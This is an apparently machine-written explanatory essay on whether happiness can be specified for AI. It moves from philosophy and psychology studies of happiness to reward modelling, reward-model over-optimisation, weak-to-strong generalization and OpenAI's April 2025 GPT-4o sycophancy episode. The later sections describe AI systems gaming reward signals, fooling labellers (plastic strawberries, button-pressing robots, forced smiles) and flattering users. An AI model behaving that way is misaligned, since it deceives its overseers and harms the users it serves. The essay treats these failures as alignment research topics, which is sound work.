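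According to life satisfaction theories, happiness is a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. The usual counterexample is a suffering artist who is depressed but wholeheartedly approves of her life because she cares more about her work than her feelings. Some philosophers accept that she is happy in her own way, but to others this sounds plainly wrong.

Haybron also doubts that people have a stable standard for judging their lives. Someone looking back on many successes and failures might reasonably score her life at four out of ten or at seven. Her values may not determine what score is good enough either, so she could be satisfied with a two or require a nine. She might feel satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being mistaken either time. This is a problem for Hibbard's 2005 version, which uses life satisfaction so that each person can express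 her own well-being. Her answer may depend on which comparison she happened to make that day.

Haybron prefers an emotional state theory, in which happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, including moods the person may hardly notice. On this view, happiness is roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety. The distressed woman is unhappy, and the small pleasure of eating a cracker makes no difference to anyone's happiness. But a calm, cheerful man might have failed at everything he cares about and say he would gladly have been more troubled and more successful. He is happy according to the theory, although his own priorities suggest that his good mood matters much less than his failures.

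A theory could combine all these elements, but it would need a rule for cases such as the artist's, where they conflict. Haybron, a leading philosopher of happiness, calls it a "mongrel concept", Ned Block's phrase for consciousness, and thinks that any precise account will have to revise ordinary usage. He therefore agrees with Habryka that the everyday concept is a mess. But in *What do we want from a theory of happiness?* (Haybron, 2003), he argues that theories should serve people's practical interests in happiness. That leaves people, rather than a superior intelligence, to work out what they want the concept for.

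### Whether a wicked person can be happy

People also disagree about whether happiness is only a state of mind. Psychologists usually count people as happy if they have many pleasant emotions, few unpleasant ones and high satisfaction with their lives. Some philosophers, from Aristotle to Philippa Foot, have argued that happiness also requires a good life. Foot denied that a Nazi commandant who thoroughly enjoyed his work in a death camp could be happy.

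*True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) tested which view ordinary usage follows. In the first study, participants read about a nurse, a janitor or an uncle who felt good almost every day, rarely felt bad and was highly satisfied with life. The nurse gave sick children vitamins in one version and poisoned them in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy. The researchers excluded anyone who did not accept what the story said about the character's feelings.

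The morally good characters received an average happiness rating of 6.34, and the bad ones 5.44. Some participants read both versions, so they could see that only the morality differed, and their average ratings were 6.48 and 5.63. The gap was about the same for academics who specialised in happiness as for people with no research training.

Two studies suggest that participants didn't rate immoral characters as less happy just because they disliked granting something good to a bad person. Phillips and colleagues showed some people a short lecture linking happiness to selfishness, discrimination and poor health. The lecture lowered their opinion of happiness, but the gap between their ratings of moral and immoral characters stayed about the same. In another study, people rated a contented white supremacist terrorist as happier (5.74) than a contented liar who used others to get ahead (5.23).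 If dislike explained the effect, the terrorist should have scored lower than the liar.

The last study compared immorality with other kinds of misfortune. Some characters differed in how morally they lived, and others in wealth, work or where they lived. Half the participants also learned that the characters felt good and were satisfied with their lives.

| What differed | Feelings described? | Good version | Bad version |
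|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | no | 4.65 | 2.20 |
| Morality | yes | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| Wealth, work or place | no | 5.76 | 2.57 |
| Wealth, work or place | yes | 6.49 | 6.20 |

Without information about feelings, participants assumed that poor people with terrible jobs were unhappy. Once participants learned that these people felt good, poverty and bad jobs made almost no difference to how happy they rated them. The effect of morality on the ratings also shrank, but a difference of 1.36 points remained. Phillips and colleagues concluded that morality is one of the criteria in the ordinary concept of happiness.

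They suggest that happiness may be a "dual character" concept, like "scientist", with one set of criteria for outward features and another for a deeper value. A physics professor who runs experiments but has no interest in the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people tend to say that she is not truly a scientist. A speaker who calls the poisoner happy but not truly happy may likewise be applying two standards without contradicting herself.

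*Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023, draft) reanalysed the first study and found a division among participants that was not visible in the averages. Among participants who read both versions, 67% rated the good and bad characters as equally happy. The proportion was about 80% for the nurse but only 50% for the uncle, who in the bad version rapes his niece. Some participants explained that he was too sick to be really happy. Others thought that the janitor, who stole from students to buy alcohol, had a drinking problem. These participants may have had a purely psychological concept of happiness and doubted that such a person could feel as good as described.

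Kneer and Haybron wrote pairs of stories, each pairing a good character with one whose cruelty is accepted by their own community. In one pair, the characters are a slave-owning planter in the early nineteenth-century American South and a doctor. In another, they are a warrior who tortures captives and a trader who shows mercy. All four are cheerful and untroubled. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy, and about the same proportion said that by "happy" they meant only a positive state of mind.

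In *The folk concept of the good life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) repeated the comparison with 283 people and a third pair of stories about businessmen. They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Immorality lowered ratings of happiness by 0.36 and ratings of "doing well" by 0.43, but ratings of "leads a good life" by 1.02. About a quarter of the participants accounted for the effect on happiness.

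Identical ratings may exaggerate how many people ignore morality. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, and a participant who gave the planter a 7 could not rate the doctor higher, even if she thought the doctor was slightly happier. The answers to the direct question do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Phillips and colleagues also have some evidence that people didn't imagine the bad characters were secretly miserable. When asked whether a character "feels good" instead of "is happy", people gave the good and bad characters almost the same scores, 6.60 and 6.57. But someone can feel good most of the time and still be disturbed underneath, like the woman who keeps herself busy.

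Research publicised by the Cognitive Science Society supports a view between the two. It found that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony. They doubted that wicked people usually have it, but called a bad person happy if they believed he was at peace with himself. This would explain why the planter, who sleeps well at night, seems happier than the uncle.

These experiments show some disagreement, but it is limited. Perhaps a fifth to a third of participants let morality affect their answers, and even they often rated the bad characters only slightly lower. But most participants were American, and Haybron notes that translators struggle to find equivalents of "happy" in other languages. An AI used by billions of people would have to deal with more variation than these figures show.

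### Pain during and after

Conflicts within one person would support Habryka's argument more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman looked for such conflicts by comparing what people felt at each moment with how they later judged the whole experience.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way, then continued for 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When asked to choose one trial to repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter trial and more.

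Kahneman suggested that this happens because people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose a student rates her pain every 10 seconds. In the short trial she gives six ratings of 8, and in the long trial she gives the same six ratings followed by three of 5.

| Measure | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total of all readings | 48 | 63 |
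| Average of the worst and last readings | 8 | 6.5 |

The long trial involves more pain but leaves a better memory.

Patients show the same pattern. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had people report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Their later judgements depended on the worst pain and the pain near the end, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. Those patients rated the whole procedure less unpleasant (4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 for the others) and were slightly more likely to return for another.

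Adding the extra minutes to the procedure makes the patient feel worse at the time but remember it as less unpleasant. A machine that looks after her happiness could learn both effects from data about her feelings, but it could not learn from that data which effect should decide whether it adds the minutes.

It is less clear that the patient's concept of happiness is incoherent. These experiments measured pain and memory, and people can apply a coherent concept to facts they remember badly. A student who chose the longer trial might change her mind if she saw her own readings. Or she might care about how an experience develops as well as how much pain it contains. Some philosophers defend a similar view about whole lives, in which a happy ending counts for more than an equally happy middle. A real conflict would remain only if she knew all this and still judged the longer trial both better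 and worse in the same respect.

People also mispredict their future feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after their university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure reported being about as happy as those who had received it.

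Part of this error may come from how researchers ask the questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that people often predict how they will feel about an event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. A professor can correctly predict that she will be miserable about losing her post and still say she is happy in general when surveyed during a pleasant week. They found that predictions were much more accurate when both questions were about the same thing.

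Mistaken predictions are a practical problem for any machine that relies on people to say which future would make them happier, because they may be wrong. But these mistakes don't make their concept of happiness incoherent, just as wrongly expecting a train at noon doesn't mean that someone misunderstands what a train is.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Hibbard's machine also had to compare people, since it was supposed to put the least happy first. Researchers usually compare people's happiness using survey answers. The Happier Lives Institute gives the standard question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes the psychologist Michael Argyle: "If people say they are happy then they are happy." But even if people can't be wrong about being happy, one person's 7 may stand for a different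 level of happiness from another's.

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a problem that would remain even if everyone used the numbers in the same way. The answers rank people but do not show whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Suppose three people in one town all answer 5, and three in another answer 2, 4 and 8. The first town has the higher average. But if each step up the scale adds more happiness than the one before, squaring the answers might represent people's happiness better. Squaring keeps everyone in the same order but gives the second town the higher average.

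| | First town (5, 5, 5) | Second town (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 5 | 4.67 |
| Average after squaring | 25 | 28 |
| Middle answer | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest answer | 5 | 2 |

Bond and Lang showed that this is a general problem for the usual statistical methods. Suppose happiness in each group follows a bell-shaped curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how spread out people are. A researcher who replaces each score h by e^(ch), where c is a positive number, preserves everyone's order but makes the steps larger towards the top. The new average is

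e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The spread now affects the average. If one group has μ = 6 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 5.8 and σ = 1.5, the second group has the higher average whenever c is greater than 0.32. A similar formula that stretches the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking when the group with the higher average is also more spread out. The ranking cannot be reversed this way only if the groups have exactly the same spread. Bond and Lang applied such changes to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of income and unemployment, and could reverse the standard findings in all of them.

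A reversal is always possible in principle, but it may require an implausible scale. At c = 0.32, the step from 9 to 10 is about 18 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. If people's real scales are roughly even, reversals like this one won't occur.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found indirect evidence that the scales are fairly even. They analysed surveys that followed about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People's chance of later leaving their job, partner or neighbourhood, or of going to hospital, fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction. A single rating of feelings also predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of economic and social facts.

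This shows that the numbers carry information, which would be surprising if people chose them arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence that each step on the scale represents the same difference in happiness. The chance of leaving a job might rise unevenly as people become less happy, and this could offset uneven steps in the scale, making the relationship between the numbers and leaving look even.

Researchers have since tried to avoid or test the assumption about step sizes. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, recommend comparing medians, the middle answers, because stretching the scale cannot change their order. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used how long people take to answer. Someone who is clearly happy answers faster than someone on the border between two options, so response times give clues about differences between people who chose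 the same option. They rejected the usual statistical assumptions in some cases, but found the overall evidence consistent with the general conclusions researchers draw from them.

Hibbard's aim of helping the least happy avoids part of Bond and Lang's problem. In the example, the second town has the least happy person no matter how anyone stretches the scale. But the machine would still need people to use the numbers in the same way, and Bond and Lang's tests suggest that different groups do not. Haybron gives the possible example of the French, who might report less happiness than Americans because they present their lives less positively.

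He also compares happiness surveys to cheap thermometers, which can show that Minnesota is colder than Florida even if every reading is wrong. This comparison supports research on large groups better than it supports Hibbard's machine, which would have to decide whether one person needed help more than another. None of these disputes establishes that the concept of happiness is incoherent, since people can have a concept before they can measure it well, as they did with hot and cold.

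### Empathy, imitation and clear cases

Cannell called Habryka's point about incoherence a red herring. He said people can predict fairly well what others want in complicated situations by imagining themselves in the other person's place. A woman doesn't need a theory of happiness to choose a present for her brother. If people can make these predictions without a coherent model, a machine might too.

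This is a good reply to the claim that a useful understanding of happiness requires superhuman ability. But empathy works best when the other person is similar and the situation is familiar. The professors made large mistakes even though they only had to imagine themselves a few years later. Empathy helps even less with someone whom a machine has altered to want very little. A person who imagines being in her place will feel deprived if he keeps his own desires and content if he takes on hers. He still has to decide which reaction matters.

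A machine could also learn the inconsistent pattern itself. English has irregular verbs, and a program can learn that people say "walked" but "went" without finding a rule that covers both. In the same way, a machine could learn that most people call the contented planter happy and that a minority hesitate, or it could predict both a patient's pain during a colonoscopy and her memory of it a month later. These predictions can all be accurate even if the judgements conflict. To make them, the machine needs only enough examples of what people say, and doesn't have to understand happiness better than people do.

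However, predicting conflicting judgements does not settle what to do. A doctor must still either add the three minutes or leave them out. If a machine gives every outcome a single score, that score has to favour the feeling or the memory, or combine them with weights that somebody chose. Training on mixed labels would set the weights without anyone deliberately choosing them, based on how many labellers happened to be thinking of moods and how many of satisfaction with life.

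Labels can also hide the fact that people have no answer. A reader of *Magical Categories* joked that websites could make visitors judge difficult cases before they posted a comment. The sample question was whether Bob is truly happy, yes or no. Bob takes regular doses of a pleasure drug, reports high satisfaction, lives a normal lifespan and no longer chooses to leave his house. Many visitors would click an answer without a settled view, and a machine trained on the clicks would treat their guesses as examples of the concept. Labellers would need an option for "I don't know", and the machine would need to learn when people choose it.

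Vague concepts still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but a single grain is not a heap and a lorryload is. Suppose a man recovers from severe depression, enjoys his days again, approves of his life and remembers the year fondly. He has become happier by every main philosophical account. A machine that acted only when all the main senses of happiness agreed could do a lot of good without settling any philosophical dispute. It would need to recognise that cases like the artist's and the planter's are disputed, and not act in them.

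### How much of the argument remains

Habryka is largely right about people. The word "happy" covers several states of mind and sometimes a judgement about a person's life, and how people feel in the moment can conflict with how they remember it later. People also have no settled answer for some cases a powerful machine could create. But it doesn't follow that a machine needs superhuman ability to understand happiness as well as people do. If a weak machine learned people's untidy concept accurately, including where they disagree or don't know, its concept would be no more distorted than theirs.

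The argument is stronger if understanding happiness means knowing what people would conclude after long reflection. But people might still disagree about Bob, in which case even a superhuman machine would have no single answer to discover.

The incoherence also creates a problem for Hibbard that a more capable machine would not solve. He wanted people to teach a machine happiness by applying one familiar word, but the word does not determine whether the machine should aim at pleasant moments, fond memories, approval of one's life or a calm mind. Haybron advises researchers to decide which of these they want to measure and to ask about it in unambiguous terms. Engineers could do the same by collecting separate labels for how people feel now, how satisfied they are with their lives and how they remember the past year. The engineers would then have to decide openly how much each should count,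 the kind of choice Hibbard called political.

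## What happens when a learned measure of happiness becomes the goal

Suppose engineers have decided what they mean by happiness and trained a model to score it. While the model only sorts clips, each mistake produces one wrong label. Once a second machine is set to raise the score, it can do so by exploiting cases that the model scores too high. The harm depends on which mistakes the model makes and how heavily the second machine exploits them.

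### Learning the labeller's judgement

Training can strongly favour the concept Habryka warned about, "looks happy to a labeller". Suppose labellers watch 1,000 clips and misjudge 100, always by marking people who smile politely at work as happy. A perfect judge of happiness would disagree with 100 of the labels, an error rate of 10%, while a model of the labellers would match every label. With more clips of the same kind, the difference in the number of errors grows, from about 2 in 20 clips to 100,000 in a million.

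A model of the labellers can match their labels better than a perfect judge of happiness only if the labellers' mistakes are predictable. If labellers pressed the wrong key at random on 10% of the clips, nobody could tell which clips those were, and the best guess at any label would be the correct one. The model and the judge would then give the same answers, and each would disagree with about 10% of the labels. So a pattern in the mistakes matters more than their number. Labellers who rely on smiles will make predictable mistakes, because people smile much more in company than when they are happy alone.

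Habryka thought a machine with this concept as its goal would become very good at fooling people. He said that in the extreme case it might fill the universe with scenes that would convince someone watching a 15-second video of them, although nobody would be left to watch.

Yudkowsky (2016) describes the same problem with strawberries in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article for the reference site Arbital. An AI has to learn to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. Each label is the end of a chain of causes that runs from the farm to the strawberry, to what the second person sees, to her judgement, and to her finger. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "strawberry" doesn't fit that label, but "whatever makes the button go down"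 fits it as well as the labels for all the real strawberries. Concepts nearer the end of the chain fit the labels better, provided the learner understands that part of the chain. An AI that had learned such a concept might make a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

A woman's feelings affect her smile, which is captured in a picture. A labeller looks at the picture, forms an opinion about whether she is happy, and clicks a label. Engineers care about the woman's feelings, but the labels come from the labeller's clicks.

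Armstrong proposes a machine that asks its designers which concept they meant. Yudkowsky points out that the machine can't safely settle the question by trying things out. If it makes a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, she labels it a strawberry, which supports the wrong concept. The machine would have to describe the competing concepts to people in words, or show them the hypothetical strawberry from enough angles for them to see that it is plastic.

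He adds that the problem may appear late, because an AI might come to understand strawberries during its training and human psychology only afterwards, when it is already powerful. But being simple would not protect Hibbard's recogniser from the problem. It could share the labellers' mistakes without understanding the labellers, because the smile that misleads them is in the picture.

Yudkowsky thought engineers might be able to solve the problem by stopping the learned concept from depending on the AI's model of the labeller, or by limiting how complicated the concept may become once the AI has learned it well enough. He worried that a capable learner would rebuild the labeller's psychology inside its concept of a strawberry, as some extremely complicated property of the fruit, because this would still fit the labels better.

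### Small reward models and large language models

Developers of language models already use a two-step method much like Hibbard's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request. A reward model learned from these rankings to predict which of two answers the contractors would prefer, using the same kind of formula that Mazeika and colleagues used for pleasant videos. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

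The reward model had 6 billion adjustable settings, and the largest model trained with it had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model small to save computing power and because training a larger one could be unstable. As in Hibbard's 2001 plan, a relatively weak system learned what people approve of and supplied the reward for a much stronger one. Unlike Hibbard's recogniser, the reward model started out as a trained language model. Developers can also collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and use them to retrain the reward model, as in Hibbard's 2004 revision.

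Judged by contractors' preferences, the method worked well. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. The reward model had also learned more than individual taste. In one test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Two contractors who ranked the same answers agreed about 73% of the time.

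But a mistake that all the contractors shared would not show up in these figures. The main measure of success was the contractors' preference, so an answer that misled them would have counted as a good one. Ouyang and colleagues note that the people judging the answers usually had not written the requests and might misread what a user wanted. They say the method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with broader human values.

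### Whether a strong model copies a weak one's mistakes

If a weak recogniser trains a strong machine, the strong machine might pick up the recogniser's mistakes, or it might work out what the recogniser was getting at. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models of very different sizes. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

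recovered share = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct labels 80%, and the student 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would have recovered none of it.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

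Results were much worse on the task that matters most for Hibbard, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, which resembles Habryka's suggestion that a modest AI could supervise the next. This helped with chess puzzles but not with preferences.

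Students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, the student would reproduce its supervisor exactly and be no more accurate.

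Habryka expected more capable learners to be better at modelling their labellers' errors, but larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result. Their students had learned from human writing, which contains many more examples of human mistakes than of a small language model's mistakes, so human mistakes may be far easier for a large model to copy. Nobody trained a further model to raise the student's scores, so the experiment also doesn't show whether those scores would have stayed reliable as a goal.

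Moniri and Hassani (2025) later analysed simple mathematical models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and found three reasons why a student can outdo its teacher. The student can be less prone to fitting noise, or have an inductive bias that suits the task better. It can also learn the easy features from the teacher and take the hard ones from its own earlier training. For example, it might learn from the labels that smiles are relevant to happiness, and from its earlier training that receptionists smile as part of their job.

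The student's own knowledge helps only if something in the training lets it override the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews theory that students inherit their teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible, and that they also miss whatever the teacher cannot represent. A camera-based teacher cannot represent a feeling that doesn't show. The paper also reports that these errors can grow disastrously under distribution shift, when the teacher is confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. It proposes that the student learn which of the weak teacher's labels to trust.

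*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) moves from labels to actions, such as shopping on a simulated website. Strong models trained on weak models' attempts again beat the weak models, and recovered up to 39.4% of what a model trained on expert attempts could do. Unlike a judgement of happiness, these tasks have a definite result to check. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) returns to preferences, with a test closer to Hibbard's problem. A weak reward model supervises a strong one on one set of preferences, and researchers then test the strong one on other preferences.

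### How far a machine can push a measure

Carlsmith's point about the most cat-like image applies to reward models too, because a search for high scores also finds the answers they overrate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then chose answers using a small model's scores and checked those scores against the large model's.

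The simplest way to choose is best-of-n: a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The more answers there are, the further the chosen one tends to be from what the language model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance by *d*, the square root of a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with a natural logarithm. They found that the true gain follows

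gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* says how fast the gain rises at first, and *b* how fast the reward model's mistakes eat into it. The gain is greatest at *d* = *a*/2*b* and has vanished at *d* = *a*/*b*. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the peak is at 5 and the gain is gone at 10.

| *d* | Answers to choose from | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
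| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

Beyond 10, the chosen answers are worse than the language model's ordinary ones, although the reward model's score for them may still be rising.

With these values, best-of-n would reach the peak only at about 200 billion answers to one question, far more than anyone generates. With a worse reward model, where *b* is 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers and is half as high. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of a test with 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. Its predictions for larger values of *d* are extrapolations.

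Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting model, because each round of training builds on the last. The formula for the true score is then *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score with both methods. Ouyang and colleagues had added a penalty for moving away from the starting model to guard against this fall in the true score. In tests by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the distance but did not improve the true score at any given distance.

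Simple random errors would not explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell-shaped curves with the same spread. Half of any rise in the measured score is then real, so a machine that maximizes the score wastes half its effort but does no harm. Gao and colleagues saw the true score go down, so either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the reward models were making some other sort of mistake. A measure of happiness that overrates polite smiles has an error that is not random, so a machine that maximizes it could make people less happy.

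"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compares two language models trained against the same reward model, one five times the size of the other. The larger one didn't exploit the reward model more. The quality of both models' outputs peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. That is mildly reassuring for Hibbard, but a fivefold difference in size is tiny compared with the difference he had in mind.

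Later researchers found a similar pattern in some newer methods, which train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, reports that the reinforcement learning formula still fits. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, much as a model learning about happiness might rely on smiles. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

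The most recent law brings in the amount of data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the engineers allow. The smaller of the two sets the limit, so once K passes log M, further optimisation brings nothing without more comparisons. And comparisons help slowly. To double the gain, an engineer has to quadruple log M, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The law fitted very well in tests where a model with 70 billion settings played the part of the human judges and models with 0.6 to 4 billion learned from it.

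All these experiments treat another model's ratings of written answers as the truth. They show that optimizing for an imperfect measure helps for a while and then stops helping or does damage, and that the turning point depends on how good the measure is. We can't tell from them where the turning point would be for human happiness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

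Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. It also said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

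The usual checks did not stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also showed the new version to some users and the old one to others. The new one did well, and the company released it. This comparison had the same weakness as the reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a post by Ryan Lowe, who helped to create InstructGPT, in which he said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

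A thumbs-up resembles Hibbard's smile because it is a quick sign of approval from the person the machine is supposed to please. A user can give one after being told that a bad idea is brilliant. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In such conversations, the answer that pleases someone now can easily differ from the one that is good for him later.

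The episode is good evidence that users' approval can rise while a model's behaviour gets worse in its makers' own opinion. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the diagnosis is OpenAI's own and a firmer one would require training the same model with and without the thumbs signal. We also can't tell from the clicks whether the users who liked the sycophantic version ended up less happy. Researchers could test this in a trial by recording how people rate each reply and asking them weeks later how their lives are going. Comparing the two would help engineers judge how far to trust the clicks. Such trials are feasible. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, lists a randomised trial that the company and the MIT Media Lab ran on chatbots' psychosocial effects.

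### Turner's challenge

The argument so far assumes that a machine rewarded for a score will try to raise the score. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned this assumption with an example close to Hibbard's. A person watches a robot through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the robot makes her smile. Training continues on harder and harder tasks until the robot is generally intelligent. Turner asked what exactly goes wrong.

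Two standard answers are that the robot kills her and presses the button for ever, or that it paralyses her face into a smile. Turner thought both assume too much about what the robot would want. If rewards only strengthen whatever came just before them, as Pope also argued, years of training might leave the robot with many habits, each triggered by different circumstances, and no single desire for smiles or button presses. Turner was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that cares only about some familiar quantity, such as the number of happy people. He still expected something to go wrong, but could imagine outcomes that were "bad but not horrible".

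Wentworth replied that training favours compact solutions. A general ability to solve problems, combined with a few simple aims, can produce the same behaviour as a long list of separate habits while using less of a network's capacity. He guessed that human values come from tens of simple built-in signals. The robot's aims would be fairly few and would match the reward almost perfectly during training, though they need not be smiles or button presses.

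Turner answered that constantly searching for the best plan is slow and wasteful, and that people, the only general intelligence available to study, don't do it. Other participants doubted that neural networks tend to learn what a programmer would call the simplest program. One of them added that the simplest program might itself be a rule for producing different goals in different situations. For example, a person can try to checkmate an opponent in chess and to score in football without consulting a single goal that covers both.

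In another reply, a participant suggested that the order in which a robot learns things could affect what it ends up valuing. Early in training, the robot does not know about the button, so it develops habits that lead to reward indirectly, such as making people laugh. These habits are well established by the time it understands the button. A new habit that earned ten times as much reward would replace them, but one that earned only 10% more might never do so. The robot would then value something that happens before the smile, possibly something very strange. The participant thought this applied mainly to less advanced systems, because a strategic planner could compare the new habit with the old.

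Language models complicate this because a robot built on one would know from its training text that AI systems in stories seize their reward. It might try the same simply because the text makes that the likely next step, and if it succeeded, the reward would strengthen the behaviour. Turner answered that knowing about reward is different from wanting it. He knows that his own brain has a reward system, but it isn't what he mainly cares about. A later commenter pointed out that trained systems have exploited their reward, so engineers have to take the possibility seriously even if the theory leaves it open.

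### What this does to the smiley faces

Several people in these discussions denied that anyone had meant the smiley faces as a forecast. One researcher said he had often told such stories to show that nobody knew how to rule them out, and that something equally bad but harder to foresee might happen instead. Another thought Yudkowsky would expect a real system to end up with a goal too odd to describe in a short phrase. On this reading, Turner's argument does little to weaken the critics' case, because it replaces one unpredictable outcome with another. It does weaken the direct inference from "rewarded for smiles" to "wants smiles".

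How much Turner's objection matters also depends on how engineers use the measure. That argument is about reinforcement learning, where the reward shapes a machine's habits and then plays no further part in its choices. Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, whatever habits the language model has learned. Cannell's proposal to grade predicted outcomes and carry out the plan with the highest grade works the same way on a larger scale. Hibbard's 2001 plan combines the two approaches, with machines learning from people's happiness and also using predictions of future happiness as values. The more a machine chooses its plans by their predicted score, the less Turner's objection applies and the more the results on over-optimisation do.

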